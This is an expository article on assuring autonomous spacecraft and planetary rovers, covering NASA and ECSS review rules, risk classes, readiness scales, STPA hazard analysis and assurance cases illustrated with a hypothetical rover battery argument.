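# Assuring autonomous spacecraft and planetary rovers

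## Onboard autonomy and the people who must rely on it

Autonomous spacecraft and planetary rovers carry software that makes some of the decisions people on Earth would otherwise make, such as which way to steer around a rock or whether the battery has enough charge for one more observation before nightfall. These vehicles are expensive, and repair crews can almost never reach them after launch. Assuring them means producing evidence, from engineering analysis, mathematics, tests on Earth and experience in flight, that the software will keep the vehicle safe and still do the science. The people who have to accept this evidence range from the panel that selects a mission to the operator who sends commands to the vehicle many years later.

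Some onboard decision-making is nearly as old as planetary exploration. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), a white paper written mostly by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), traces it back to the Mariner 6 and 7 and Viking missions, whose spacecraft ran timed lists of commands and could retry the critical ones. Since then, much more of the decision-making has moved from Earth to the spacecraft.

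### Why decisions move on board

Even at the speed of light, a radio signal takes about 4 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars when the planets are closest and around 24 minutes when they are farthest apart, according to NASA's *Space Communications*. A reply takes just as long, so an operator who tried to steer a Mars rover with a joystick would see the result of each movement about 8 to 48 minutes after making it.

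Contact is also intermittent. Controllers send commands to the Perseverance rover daily through the Deep Space Network, which NASA describes as a set of giant antennas in California, Australia and Spain. Between contacts, the rover operates on its own. Other missions would have to operate for longer without human help. Amini and colleagues mention a proposed Mercury lander that would work through the night with no ground contact for six weeks, and Intrepid, a rover concept that would have to cover 1,800 km in four years, with people stepping in no more than once every 6 to 16 km. *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2025), on missions to Uranus and Neptune, cites growing contention for antenna time on the network as one reason to put more autonomy on board.

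Some events finish before anyone on Earth can react. When NASA's Curiosity rover reached Mars in August 2012, its signal took almost 14 minutes to arrive (NHPR, 2012), while the landing took what engineers called "seven minutes of terror" (the same story on KCUR, 2012). By the time engineers on Earth received the signal that the rover was entering the atmosphere, the landing had already succeeded or failed. Monitoring the landing was also hard, because the direct signal could carry only coded tones and Earth sank below the Martian horizon while the rover hung on its parachute.

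Amini and colleagues turn cases like these into a general test that compares two timescales. The first is how long it takes to get data down, work out a response and send a command back up. The second is how quickly the vehicle or its surroundings can change in a way that matters. If commanding is faster, people can stay in control. If it is slower, they have to predict what will happen and plan for it, which works well enough between planets but badly near a surface that nobody has seen. Neither approach was enough for Deep Impact, which struck the comet Tempel 1 in 2005. The impactor closed at 10 km/s on a body about 7 km across, and astronomers could not determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand, so the last steering decisions had to be made on board.

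Some uses of autonomy are helpful rather than necessary. NASA's (2015) technology roadmap for robotics includes cases where the vehicle holds much richer data than it can send home, or where deciding locally costs less. One example is AEGIS, software that finds rocks in a rover's own images and aims an instrument at them. According to figures that Amini and colleagues cite, AEGIS on Curiosity hit the preferred kind of outcrop over 93% of the time, compared with 24% for aiming blind. A mission could still operate without it. This matters for assurance because using an optional function has to be better than leaving it switched off, an alternative that a landing system doesn't have.

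### Automation, autonomy and three layers

Automation and autonomy are easy to confuse because both work without a person at the controls. Automation means carrying out a pre-planned set of instructions without human help. NASA's 2015 roadmap defines autonomy as "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently ..."

A rover's daily command sequence is automation. People on Earth plan the activities, translate them into low-level commands with fixed times and a few prepared contingencies, and send the list to the rover, which works through it. If a command fails, the rover usually abandons the rest of the sequence until the next contact.

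A rover drives autonomously when people on the ground supply a distant destination and its software finds the way. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Perseverance's navigation software keeps a height map of the ground and a cost map, and uses the costs to choose among paths. That project adds a learned estimate of hazard to the costs, with a ceiling above which the software raises a fault. The rover processes images, computes its route and drives at the same time, which *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2026) uses to show how much depends on timing. Nobody on Earth knows in advance which path the rover will take or how long it will need. NASA points out that if such a drive is part of a timed sequence, planners must allow for the worst case, and on most days this wastes power and computing time that the rover could have used.

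The distinction is not sharp. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) notes that autonomy often uses automation as a building block and need not involve artificial intelligence. It is more useful to classify onboard autonomy by how much of the vehicle the software has authority over, which gives roughly three layers.

Fault protection is the oldest form of onboard autonomy, and some spacecraft builders use the word "autonomy" for little else. It detects problems and responds without waiting for the ground, if necessary by putting the vehicle into safe mode, a minimal state in which the vehicle waits for instructions. Traditionally, each monitor compares a local measurement with a threshold and triggers a fixed response, with little modelling of how one subsystem affects another. Even a correct response can delay a mission. Amini and colleagues give the example of Dawn, whose ion engine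 had to thrust almost continuously for the spacecraft to reach the dwarf planet Ceres. Four days of missed thrust delayed its first planned orbit there by 26 days.

The next layer is software that does one demanding job, such as driving, landing or navigating towards a comet. In *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators*, Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues (2024) call this functional-level autonomy because it works within a single subsystem. Its long flight record includes several Mars rover landings, the descents of Hayabusa 2 and OSIRIS-REx to asteroids, and DART's deliberate collision with another asteroid.

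Onboard planners sit above these functions and choose among activities. A planner uses a model of the possible activities, the resources they consume (power, memory, time) and the constraints between them to build a schedule that satisfies those limits. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes CASPER, a JPL planner that keeps modifying its plan as the vehicle's state and the goals change. CASPER flew on Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite whose software analysed its images and rescheduled later ones to follow up what it had found. JPL has also built a planner for Perseverance. Such software has to reason across subsystems, and few examples have flown. As of 2024, Agia and colleagues knew of no spacecraft that had operated with end-to-end autonomy in deep space for a long part of its mission.

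### Who has to be convinced, and when

The scientist who leads a mission proposal, the principal investigator, has to persuade a selection panel or lose the competition. Amini and colleagues say the outcome depends on cost, perceived risk and science return. One Venus lander concept lost repeatedly over two decades, and their white paper suggests that autonomy would have strengthened it by making better use of the lander's short life on the surface. But the paper also says that engineers writing proposals choose hardware and software that has flown before, because anything else looks like a risk. The panel is accountable for public money and for a vehicle that may fail. Amini and colleagues want panels to consider the risk of leaving new technology out as well. They are advocates of autonomy writing to influence NASA's priorities, so their claims about its benefits should be discounted somewhat,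 but the incentive they describe to reuse flown technology is plausible even if those benefits are smaller than they think.

During design and construction, the burden shifts to the project manager and the engineers, who stand to lose budget and schedule. A new detector can be tested in the laboratory more or less by itself, but a planner affects the architecture of the whole vehicle, how the team develops and tests it, and the jobs of the people who will run it, so a late change is expensive. Mission assurance, the function that checks independently of the designers that the risks are known and acceptably controlled, also does much of its work at this stage. Its engineers must confirm that the risks are controlled before the vehicle flies, at formal reviews among other places, and an overlooked hazard reflects badly on their judgement. For EO-1, a safety review examined over 80 ways in which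 incorrect operation could harm the spacecraft, according to *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022), a survey by a JPL researcher who has worked on several of these systems.

After launch, the operators take over the vehicle. They can lose it outright, or lose track of what it is doing, since they no longer write every command themselves. They work under flight rules, which are written restrictions on what they may command, and they will want to know whether the software follows the same rules. Scientists can lose observations they may never get another chance to make if the vehicle stays safe but spends its days on the wrong rocks. They also benefit when the software detects something that would have been gone by the next contact.

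Extended operations begin once a mission has met its primary goals, when a failure matters less. Amini and colleagues recommend using every extended mission to demonstrate autonomous functions, but these demonstrations may not lead to routine use. They cite the Remote Agent Experiment, a planner and associated software that controlled the Deep Space One probe for about 48 hours in 1999, as one that was not adopted for routine science. In contrast, Chien reports that EO-1's autonomy software started as a six-month demonstration and became the satellite's main operations software, which it remained until 2017. But EO-1 orbited the Earth, where signal delay is almost negligible, and this may have made its operators easier to persuade.

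These parties need renewed assurance as a mission's conditions change. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop series chaired by Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin, concludes that an assurance argument holds only within its intended context, including the surroundings and faults that its makers assumed. It adds that different stakeholders will need different assurance. A rover that leaves bedrock for sand, or drives into its eighth year on worn wheels, is operating partly outside the conditions its original argument covered, even if its code has not changed.

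### Verification and validation

Engineers check both that a system meets its written specification (verification) and that it does what the mission needs, regardless of the specification (validation).

Suppose the specification for a rover's driving software forbids any path over a rock above a certain height. Software that always obeys passes verification. If the rover then sinks into loose sand because nobody wrote a requirement about it, validation has failed even though verification was sound. Such problems are not unusual. Chien reports that most of the anomalies on EO-1 were systems-engineering issues that surfaced in software, and that a minority were programming mistakes such as memory errors.

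NASA's taxonomy adds operational assurance, which means confirming, before or during operations, that an autonomous system is working safely and efficiently without harming other systems. This definition allows some of the checking to happen after launch, whereas with the older kind of software, engineers expected to do most of it before launch.

### Too many possible histories

They could expect this because the older software made so few choices. A sequence of ten commands in which any failure aborts the rest has eleven possible outcomes at the level of commands, since it either stops at one of the ten or finishes. A team can rehearse all eleven on a testbed, which is a copy or simulation of the vehicle. NASA similarly describes fault logic that teams verified and validated by exhaustive testing before launch.

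Software that reacts to its surroundings and picks one of three actions at each decision has $3^{20}$ possible histories after 20 decisions, or about 3.5 billion. A simulator that ran one every second would need some 110 years to get through them. After 40 decisions there are about $10^{19}$. The count is crude because many of those histories differ in ways that do not matter, and a sensible tester runs representative ones, but it also omits slopes, shadows and wheel slip, which vary continuously.

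Feedback makes autonomous software harder to test, because each decision changes the situation in which the software makes the next one. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, criticise the traditional practice of feeding recorded data to the flight computer. Such a test can show that the code runs on the processor and keeps up, but not how the vehicle behaves, since software that turns left where the recording went right will next receive an image of a place where the vehicle is not. Testing behaviour requires a closed loop, in which a simulator responds to each action, and the test's value depends on how faithful the simulator is.

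Autonomous systems are hard to predict mostly because they receive observations that nobody listed in advance, rather than because they act randomly. Hobbs and colleagues, who work on neural-network controllers, note that a trained network is typically deterministic: the same observation always produces the same action. The taxonomy lists characterising behaviour in a largely unknown environment among the main engineering challenges of autonomy. Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomica*, a JPL project on designing and testing autonomous systems, observe that the circumstances in which missions want autonomy are what make it hard to test. Chien argues that as systems grow more complex, the number of test cases explodes and the effort of design and code reviews becomes infeasible too.

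The difficulty varies across the three layers. Deep Impact's navigation software had one task during a short approach, and Amini and colleagues say that engineers could model and supervise its decisions well enough to trust it. A planner that controls a rover's power, heating, driving and instruments for months could go through vastly more sequences of events and is much less like anything that has flown. Flight experience would help, but a project has to trust the software before flying it. Hobbs and colleagues call this the "trust gap", in which systems don't get extensive opportunities for testing because they have been tested too little for anyone to trust them.

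## What a mission must show at each phase

Projects begin to close the trust gap at formal reviews, where they must present evidence before moving to the next stage. Most rules about this evidence apply to spacecraft in general, so a team that wants to fly an onboard planner has to work out for itself what many of them mean for software that chooses its own actions.

### Gates from proposal to operations

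NASA divides a project into lettered phases: concept development (A), preliminary design (B), final design and construction (C), assembly, testing and launch (D), operations (E) and closeout (F). At "key decision points", senior managers decide whether the project may enter the next phase. Engineering reviews inform those decisions, from requirements through preliminary and critical design to flight readiness.

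Five sets of rules determine most of what a mission must show at each phase. All five are in the document library for NASA's *2026 Astrophysics Small Explorers (APSMEX26) AO* (2026), a call for proposals for small astrophysics missions.

| Subject | Document | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | NPR 7120.5F, with interim directive NID 7120.148 | Interim directive: 9 December 2024 to 9 December 2025 |
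| Systems engineering and reviews | NPR 7123.1D | 5 July 2023 to 5 July 2028 |
| Risk classes | NPR 8705.4B | 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2032 |
| Software engineering | NPR 7150.2D | 8 March 2022 to 8 March 2027 |
| Software assurance and safety | NASA-STD-8739.8B | In the library as of June 2026 |

NASA's interim directive for project management (NASA, 2024) had an expiry date of December 2025, but the agency was still giving it to proposers six months after that. The software engineering rules expire in March 2027, so a mission proposed now may well be built under the rules that replace them. The risk and software directives apply to JPL, which runs the Mars rovers, only to the extent that its contract with NASA requires.

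At the proposal stage, most of the software does not exist yet. Specialists assess the proposal's technical, management and cost risk, and conventionally rate the overall risk as low, medium or high. Among other things, they check whether any new technology is mature enough. NASA measures maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. The 2026 library includes two documents about this level, one giving examples and the other covering common causes of major weaknesses in proposals.

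The 2026 competition puts heavy weight on the written proposal because NASA intends to select one proposal in a single step and take it straight into a combined Phase A and B. A two-step competition would have given several finalists a concept study to answer the evaluators' doubts.

After a mission is selected, NASA (2024) requires, in its directive on risk classes, a decision by key decision point B, the gate before preliminary design, on how much risk the mission may take. By the system requirements review or an equivalent early review, the project manager must have agreed a set of assurance objectives with the mission directorate, the chief engineer and the chief of safety and mission assurance. By then, the manager must also have started carrying out a plan that covers design, software testing and operations, and must report any departure from it at each later review. NASA (2026) has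 collected its review practice, from software requirements to flight readiness, in an electronic handbook to help teams prepare objective evidence in advance.

These obligations continue after launch. NASA's (2022) software engineering rules also cover operations and maintenance, so they apply to a new driving program that operators send to a rover years after landing.

One of the officials who must agree to the assurance objectives now has a second role. ExecutiveGov reported that, under NASA's 2026 reorganisation, the associate administrator would also serve as chief engineer. NASA's centre directors report to the associate administrator, so the same person now manages the centres and provides a technical check on projects.

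### How much risk a mission may take

How much evidence a mission must show depends heavily on its risk class. Leitner and Hyde, in *Modernizing NASA's Risk Classification System*, trace the classes to a period when every NASA mission was one of a kind and reliability came from analysis, strict quality requirements and extensive testing. The current directive has four classes. Class A has the lowest tolerance for risk and normally covers missions of very high priority and complexity. Class D has the highest, and cost and schedule matter more than technical objectives for its missions.

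The head of the mission directorate chooses the class by weighing priority, complexity, cost and planned lifetime. A planned lifetime of over five years suggests Class A and one of under a year suggests Class D, but no single factor decides the class. NASA says a ten-year mission could be Class C and a two-month mission could be Class A. Autonomy is not a separate factor, but it could count as part of "complexity and challenges", which includes the mission's technologies. The directorate has to decide how much weight to give it.

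The class has a large effect on fault tolerance, the ability to keep operating correctly after a specified number of faults. A Class A project must design for any critical failure that would prevent it from meeting its mission objectives, injure someone or damage other property. A Class D project must design only for failures that would injure someone or damage other property, and may accept that one fault will destroy its own vehicle.

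Fault-tolerance rules suit a broken heater better than a bad decision. A spare heater will probably work when the first one fails, but a second computer running the same planner on the same data will usually make the same mistake. NASA's definition of a fault is broad enough to include software and operational anomalies, so the rules also cover bad decisions. The project has to find a form of fault tolerance that works against them, such as a separate function that stops the vehicle.

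### Software classes and independent checks

Software has its own classes, which also use letters but mean something different. Class A software is for vehicles that carry people, and Class B is for other space systems. Mission support software is Class C, and research and technology software is Class D. An uncrewed Class A rover would therefore normally run Class B software. If more than one class seems to apply, NASA tells projects to use the higher one.

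NASA's minimum requirements depend on the software's class and on a separate judgement of whether it is safety-critical. The project records these requirements in a matrix and must give its reasons and state the risk for any it does not fully implement. An autonomy team can use the matrix to explain why a particular requirement makes little sense for its planner, but it must convince whoever holds authority over that requirement.

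Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means that an organisation outside the project does some of the checking with its own staff and budget. NASA requires it for its largest projects and for medium-sized ones in risk class A or B, and can order it for others. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, rather than the project, makes the final decision on any request to relax the requirement.

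Software can also change class. Under NASA's *SWE-021*, the project manager must then update the project's plans and supplier contracts to meet the new requirements. A function can outgrow its original purpose, as EO-1's demonstration software did. If this also moves the software into a higher class, the team must supply the documents and checks it could omit before, even if the software has a good flight record.

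### The same function on two missions

Suppose two rovers use the same software to choose a path around rocks. One is a flagship in risk class A, and the other is a small demonstrator in risk class D that will operate for three months. Under NASA's rules, their teams would need roughly the following.

| | Flagship rover, Class A | Small demonstrator, Class D |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance objectives | Usually a matrix written for the project | Can use NASA's standard set for Class D |
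| Fault tolerance | Must also protect the mission's objectives | Must protect people and other property |
| Reliability analysis | All applicable objectives, with written reasons for leaving any out | Items whose failure could cause injury or outside damage |
| Software class | B | Probably B, unless the team can justify a lower one |
| Software assurance standard | Applies | Applies |
| IV&V | Required | Not normally required |

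The flagship team has to show that a bad choice of path is very unlikely to end the mission. To do so, it must analyse what happens if the map is wrong or the wheels slip, and demonstrate that another safeguard will stop the drive in time. The demonstrator's team can argue that losing the rover is acceptable because the experiment is meant to find out whether the software works.

Testing varies less across the mission classes. For Classes B and C, NASA expects complete system testing, with end-to-end tests of critical functions on the flight software wherever possible. The testing entry for Class A repeats the wording of the safety row, apparently by mistake, but reviewers are unlikely to expect less testing from a flagship mission.

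If the demonstrator's rover travelled on the flagship's lander, its team would also have to show that a failure could not damage the host. NASA lets a directorate give different risk classes to parts of a mission with distinct objectives, so the experiment could fly this way without having to meet the flagship's standard throughout.

Some demonstrators fall outside the risk classes because the directive does not apply to projects that NASA manages as research and technology, although they may adopt its objectives voluntarily. The exemption makes it easier to get flight experience, but a successful demonstration may then give the flagship's reviewers little of the analysis they need.

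### European standards

European missions generally follow the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which customers such as the European Space Agency write into their contracts. The project-planning standard, ECSS-M-ST-10, has phases from 0 to F and similar reviews, from requirements through design and qualification to flight readiness. ECSS-E-ST-40 covers software engineering, and ECSS-Q-ST-80 covers software product assurance, the European counterpart of NASA's software assurance.

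The main difference is that ECSS bases the strictness of its requirements on how severe the consequences of a software failure could be. It has four criticality categories. Software that could cause a catastrophe, such as a loss of life, belongs in category A. Software that could lose the mission normally belongs in B, while C and D cover lesser damage. Driving software that could tip a rover over would normally face stricter requirements than software that picks rocks to photograph, even though both are autonomous and run on the same vehicle. This seems a better match for autonomy than NASA's software classes, which depend more on the type of system. But engineers can only assign the right category if they foresee what a bad decision by the software might lead to.

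### Where the rules mention autonomy

The ECSS operability standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11, defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. At E1 the ground controls execution, with limited onboard functions for safety. At E2 the spacecraft carries out operations planned in advance, such as a time-tagged command sequence. At E3 it can adapt those operations, and at E4 it works towards goals, for example with an onboard planner. Customers can use these levels to specify the capability they want, but the strictness of the software checks still depends mainly on criticality. ECSS also has a handbook on machine learning, which offers guidance but adds no requirements.

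NASA's software engineering directive has sections on safety-critical software, automatically generated code, reuse and cybersecurity, but none on autonomy. Some of its requirements for safety-critical software fit fixed sequences much better than planners. For example, software must move safely between predefined, known states, and it must reject commands that arrive out of sequence if this could cause a hazard. Engineers can check both requirements fairly directly when the software follows a fixed list. A planner chooses the order itself and may combine activities in ways nobody listed, so engineers must first restate the requirements as limits that every plan must respect. NASA has handbook topics on artificial intelligence in software engineering and software assurance, but these are only guidance.

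The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, accounts for autonomy more explicitly. It rates software by combining the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has, including "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" control (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*). Giving the same program more authority can therefore increase the scrutiny it needs, which is sensible for a planner that first advises operators and later acts by itself.

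### Why readiness levels fit autonomy poorly

NASA developed technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1970s and formalised the current scale in the 1990s. At TRL 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At TRL 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at TRL 5 they work in a relevant environment. TRL 6 requires a model or prototype of the system or subsystem to work in a relevant environment, and TRL 7 requires a prototype to work in its operational environment. At TRL 8 the finished system has passed its qualification tests, and at TRL 9 it has succeeded on a real mission.

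The TRL scale lets a proposal panel compare a camera, a battery and a thruster on a common basis. It works because engineers can describe the relevant environment for these parts with a manageable set of ranges, such as temperature, vibration and radiation. The environment for a rover's driving software also includes slopes, shadows, map errors and the goals people give it. Nobody can list all the combinations, so it is unclear how much of this environment a test must cover before the software reaches TRL 6.

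A high TRL can therefore mislead. Driving software might earn TRL 9 after years of working on Mars, and then be sent unchanged to the Moon's south pole, where low sunlight casts long shadows. The code is just as mature, but its record on Mars is weaker evidence that it will recognise a rock there. Hardware has this problem too. A motor that works on Mars may fail on Venus, but an engineer can usually see from the motor's specifications that the new conditions are outside the tested range.

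Hobbs and colleagues give further reasons. An autonomous system's performance lies in its decisions and their outcomes, which are harder to track than mass or power. It also depends on the quality and frequency of the data the system receives. Autonomy takes over authority from human operators, whose judgement the older scale assumed. Engineers cannot fully reproduce space conditions on the ground, and a mistake during an orbital test could cause a collision, so the later levels are expensive to reach.

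On the scale of Machine Learning Readiness Levels that Hobbs and colleagues summarise, a deployed system drops from level 9 to level 7 when it is changed in response to monitoring or user feedback. For a spacecraft, this would mean repeating some of the qualification work after each such change.

### Two proposed scales

Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) Levels came out of a partnership between NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. Hobbs and colleagues intend them to supplement technology readiness levels (TRLs). There are two separate nine-level scales, one for the readiness of the autonomy and one for people's trust in it.

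| Level | Readiness of the autonomy | Trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea and a possible use, but no code | The designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 2 | Research code works in simplified simulations | The designer understands how it performs |
| 3 | Early prototypes show the core functions | A tester accepts and understands it |
| 4 | A full prototype runs in simulation, though not in real time | A tester does so across several conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
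| 5 | It runs in real time on highly realistic inputs | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation |
| 6 | Flight-standard code meets qualification criteria on relevant computers | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in the final environment or a close copy | An operator does so in the operational environment |
| 8 | The complete system passes all formal tests, including stress tests | An operator does so across several conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
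| 9 | It has succeeded on several programmes, and people keep monitoring it | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

Scoring maturity and trust separately shows when the two don't match. High trust in immature software suggests overconfidence, while operators with little trust in mature software may leave a useful function switched off. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary neural network that docks two satellites. Testing begins with a model that treats the spacecraft as a point and progresses to ground hardware. At level 7, a real satellite in orbit practises with a simulated partner, so the two cannot collide. At level 8, two real spacecraft approach each other in stages, and the software requests operator approval before each stage.

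The STAR scale is stricter than TRLs in at least one respect. TRL 9 requires success in mission operations, while STAR level 9 requires it on several programmes, so EO-1's software could run one satellite for years without reaching level 9. Requiring several programmes partly addresses the dependence on circumstances, although success on similar missions would be weak evidence that the software would work on a very different one.

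Other parts need work. Level 4 requires a "relatively small but sufficient" number of test scenarios without explaining how to tell what is sufficient. Level 5 accepts tests on recorded mission data instead of requiring closed-loop tests. The published description of level 7 repeats level 3's wording that programmers have coded early prototypes, even though level 6 requires flight-standard code. That looks like an editing error, but a project would have to correct it before using the scale in a contract. The trust scale records whether people accept and understand the system, but people can misjudge both whether to accept it and how well they understand it.

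Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, have a different aim. They adapt the familiar levels for self-driving cars to help engineers explain a satellite's capabilities to lawmakers, officials and the public:

- **Level 0:** People on the ground decide everything except automatic entry into safe mode.
- **Level 1:** The spacecraft also assesses its own situation and reports it.
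- **Level 2:** It forecasts risks and proposes responses, but people must start any action.
- **Level 3:** It can deal with faults and risks without approval, and proposes plans for the mission.
- **Level 4:** It makes and carries out mission plans, then reports what it did.
- **Level 5:** It also sets the mission's parameters, with occasional oversight from the ground.

These levels describe how much authority the software has, not how well it has been tested, so an untested planner could be at Level 4. A single level for the whole spacecraft also hides differences between functions. A rover that finds its own way but follows a daily plan from Earth would be hard to place, because its driving is much more autonomous than its planning. The names are also somewhat confusing, because Baker and Phillips call Level 4 "full automation" even though a spacecraft that makes its own plans is autonomous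 by NASA's definition.

Baker and Phillips also propose equivalent levels for ground stations, and suggest these may be the best place to start. Engineers can test, adjust and come to trust algorithms faster on the ground than on a satellite. A project could run a planner on the ground to gather evidence about it before its flight review, although the ground version would not face the same computing limits or gaps in contact.

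Neither scale appears to have become part of formal assurance. Hobbs and colleagues asked readers to report their experiences with theirs, "whether successful or problematic". The library for NASA's 2026 call lists neither scale among its rules and guidance. Teams can still use STAR Levels privately to look for gaps in their evidence, but they must use TRLs to argue for readiness in a NASA proposal.

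## Hazard analysis and assurance cases

To show that a planner is safe, a team uses hazard analysis to identify what could go wrong and an assurance case to explain, with evidence, why it believes it has dealt with those hazards. Both methods are older than onboard planners, and engineers have had to adapt them to software that can cause an accident while working exactly as its designers intended.

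### Broken parts and unsafe commands

A hypothetical solar-powered rover must keep enough charge in its battery to heat its electronics overnight. Engineers have two traditional ways to analyse what could go wrong. In a fault tree, they start with the accident, here a flat battery, and work backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or". The battery might go flat because the solar panel fails, or because a heater sticks on and the switch that should cut it off fails too. If the panel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the mission, the heater and the switch each have a 1 in 100 chance, and the failures are independent, the chance of a flat battery from these causes is about $0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0011$. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers instead list the parts, identify how each one can fail, and work forwards to the effects.

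Methods such as fault tree analysis work well for parts that break. An analyst can add "the planner schedules too long a drive" to a fault tree, but only after thinking of it, and it is hard to assign a probability to a choice that is not random. The rover could also run out of charge with every part working. For example, a drive that is harmless at noon may use up the energy needed for overnight heating if it starts at four in the afternoon.

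Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), deals with accidents of this kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes STPA as treating an accident as a problem of control rather than of failure.

The team first names the losses it wants to avoid, such as the loss of the rover, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to those losses in the worst surroundings. A charge too low to last a cold night is a hazard. Next, the team draws a diagram of what controls what. Operators send goals to the planner, the planner passes activities to an executive (the software that starts and stops them), the executive commands the motors, and reports of charge and progress come back up. In the third step, the team takes each command in the diagram and looks for four ways in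 which it could be unsafe. For the command to drive, they might find these:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The rover stays in the shadow of a cliff, where its panel cannot recharge the battery |
| The software gives it when it should not | The drive starts with too little charge left for the night |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The drive starts before another activity ends, and together they draw too much power |
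| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The wheels slip in sand, and the drive eats into the charge that the heaters need |

Finally, the team asks how each of these could happen. The planner might start a drive with too little charge because a sensor reads high, because its model underestimates how much power the heaters use, or because an operator gave it the wrong goals. The team turns the answers into requirements and, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), can trace each one back to the hazard and the loss that justify it. This helps when a manager under pressure asks whether a requirement is necessary.

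Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, consider STPA well suited to systems that change their own behaviour while running. They applied an extended version to three such systems from the literature and concluded that it was applicable. This is a weaker result than showing that it finds more hazards than a fault tree would. STPA gives no probabilities and can find hazards only in interactions drawn on the diagram.

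### A case for the battery

An assurance case consists of a top-level claim, supporting evidence, an argument that connects them, and the assumptions on which the argument depends. A defeater is a reason to think that the argument may fail.

Let the hypothetical rover's battery hold 1,000 watt-hours (Wh), with a minimum of 300 Wh. The top claim is that the battery never falls below its minimum charge. The planner predicts the charge at every moment of a plan before accepting it, so the team can divide the top claim in two. If $\hat{E}(t)$ is the predicted charge at time $t$ and $E(t)$ is the actual charge, then

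$$\hat{E}(t) \ge 400 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{E}(t) - E(t) \le 100 \quad\text{together imply}\quad E(t) \ge 300.$$

The team now has to support both parts.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never accepts a plan in which the predicted charge falls below 400 Wh | Model checking of the acceptance rule, and runs on a testbed | The model matches the flight code |
| The actual charge is never more than 100 Wh below the prediction | Measurements of the power that each activity, the heaters and the solar panel use or supply | Nights are no colder than in the heater tests, the battery has not aged, and the charge reading is accurate |

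In a typical assurance case, the lower claims support the one above without guaranteeing it, according to *CoDefeater* (2024), which studies whether language models can find defeaters. In this argument, the higher claim follows from the lower ones by arithmetic, so any weakness must be in the evidence or the assumptions.

One afternoon the battery holds 700 Wh, and the planner considers a 90-minute drive that uses a net 100 watts, which would leave 550 Wh. The heaters averaged 10 watts in the tests, so they should use 140 Wh over a 14-hour night, and the predicted minimum is 410 Wh. The planner accepts the drive. But winter has come since the tests, and the heaters now draw 18 watts. They use 252 Wh overnight, leaving the battery at 298 Wh by morning. The top claim is false, although the planner followed its rule and no part broke.

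*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a reading of 298 Wh from Mars that contradicts it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as the discovery before launch that the heater tests left out winter nights.

A backup doesn't necessarily help. A separate monitor that stops all activities when the charge falls to 350 Wh would catch a drive that ran too long. On the winter night, though, the charge only falls that low after about 11 hours of darkness, when the drive is long over and only the heating is left to switch off. And if the monitor and the planner share a charge sensor that reads high, both will overestimate the charge.

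The team could update the planner's assumed heater power with the season and record the temperature range in which the claim holds, so that operators know when to stop relying on it. This would be better than assuming 18 watts every night, which would force the planner to cut the drive from 90 minutes to just under 30 to keep the predicted minimum at 400 Wh. In summer, that cut would be unnecessary.

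### Who argues against the system?

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to fly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about companies that assess their own AI models, calls constructing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, because developers may aim to demonstrate safety rather than find out impartially whether the system is safe. Engineers who assess their own planner have much the same incentive. *CoDefeater* gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those who worked on its safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

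*Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that competent outside reviewers are an effective defence, but that they tend to examine a case only periodically and mostly near the end. It proposes that the people writing the case search for defeaters throughout and document them in the case, much as safety engineers keep a hazard log. It also proposes a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the battery, the countercase would have to describe a sol on which the charge falls below 300 Wh, which would probably lead its writers to consider winter conditions.

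The search for defeaters can itself become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search suffers from confirmation bias too and depends on the reviewers' expertise. *Defeater Cards* (2026) also criticizes "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and suggests recording each defeater with its rationale, assumptions and severity. This should help most with defeaters that the team has dismissed, because a later reviewer could see, for example, that someone ruled out cold nights based on one summer's weather, and reopen the question.

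Some researchers want to express confidence in a case as a number. SRI, a research institute in California, explains in *assurance cases* how to combine it with a record of successful operation. In the simplest version, let $p$ be the probability, judging by the assurance case, that the software has no relevant fault, and let $q$ be the chance that faulty software fails on any one sol. After $m$ sols without a failure, the probability that the software is free of faults is

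$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-q)^m}.$$

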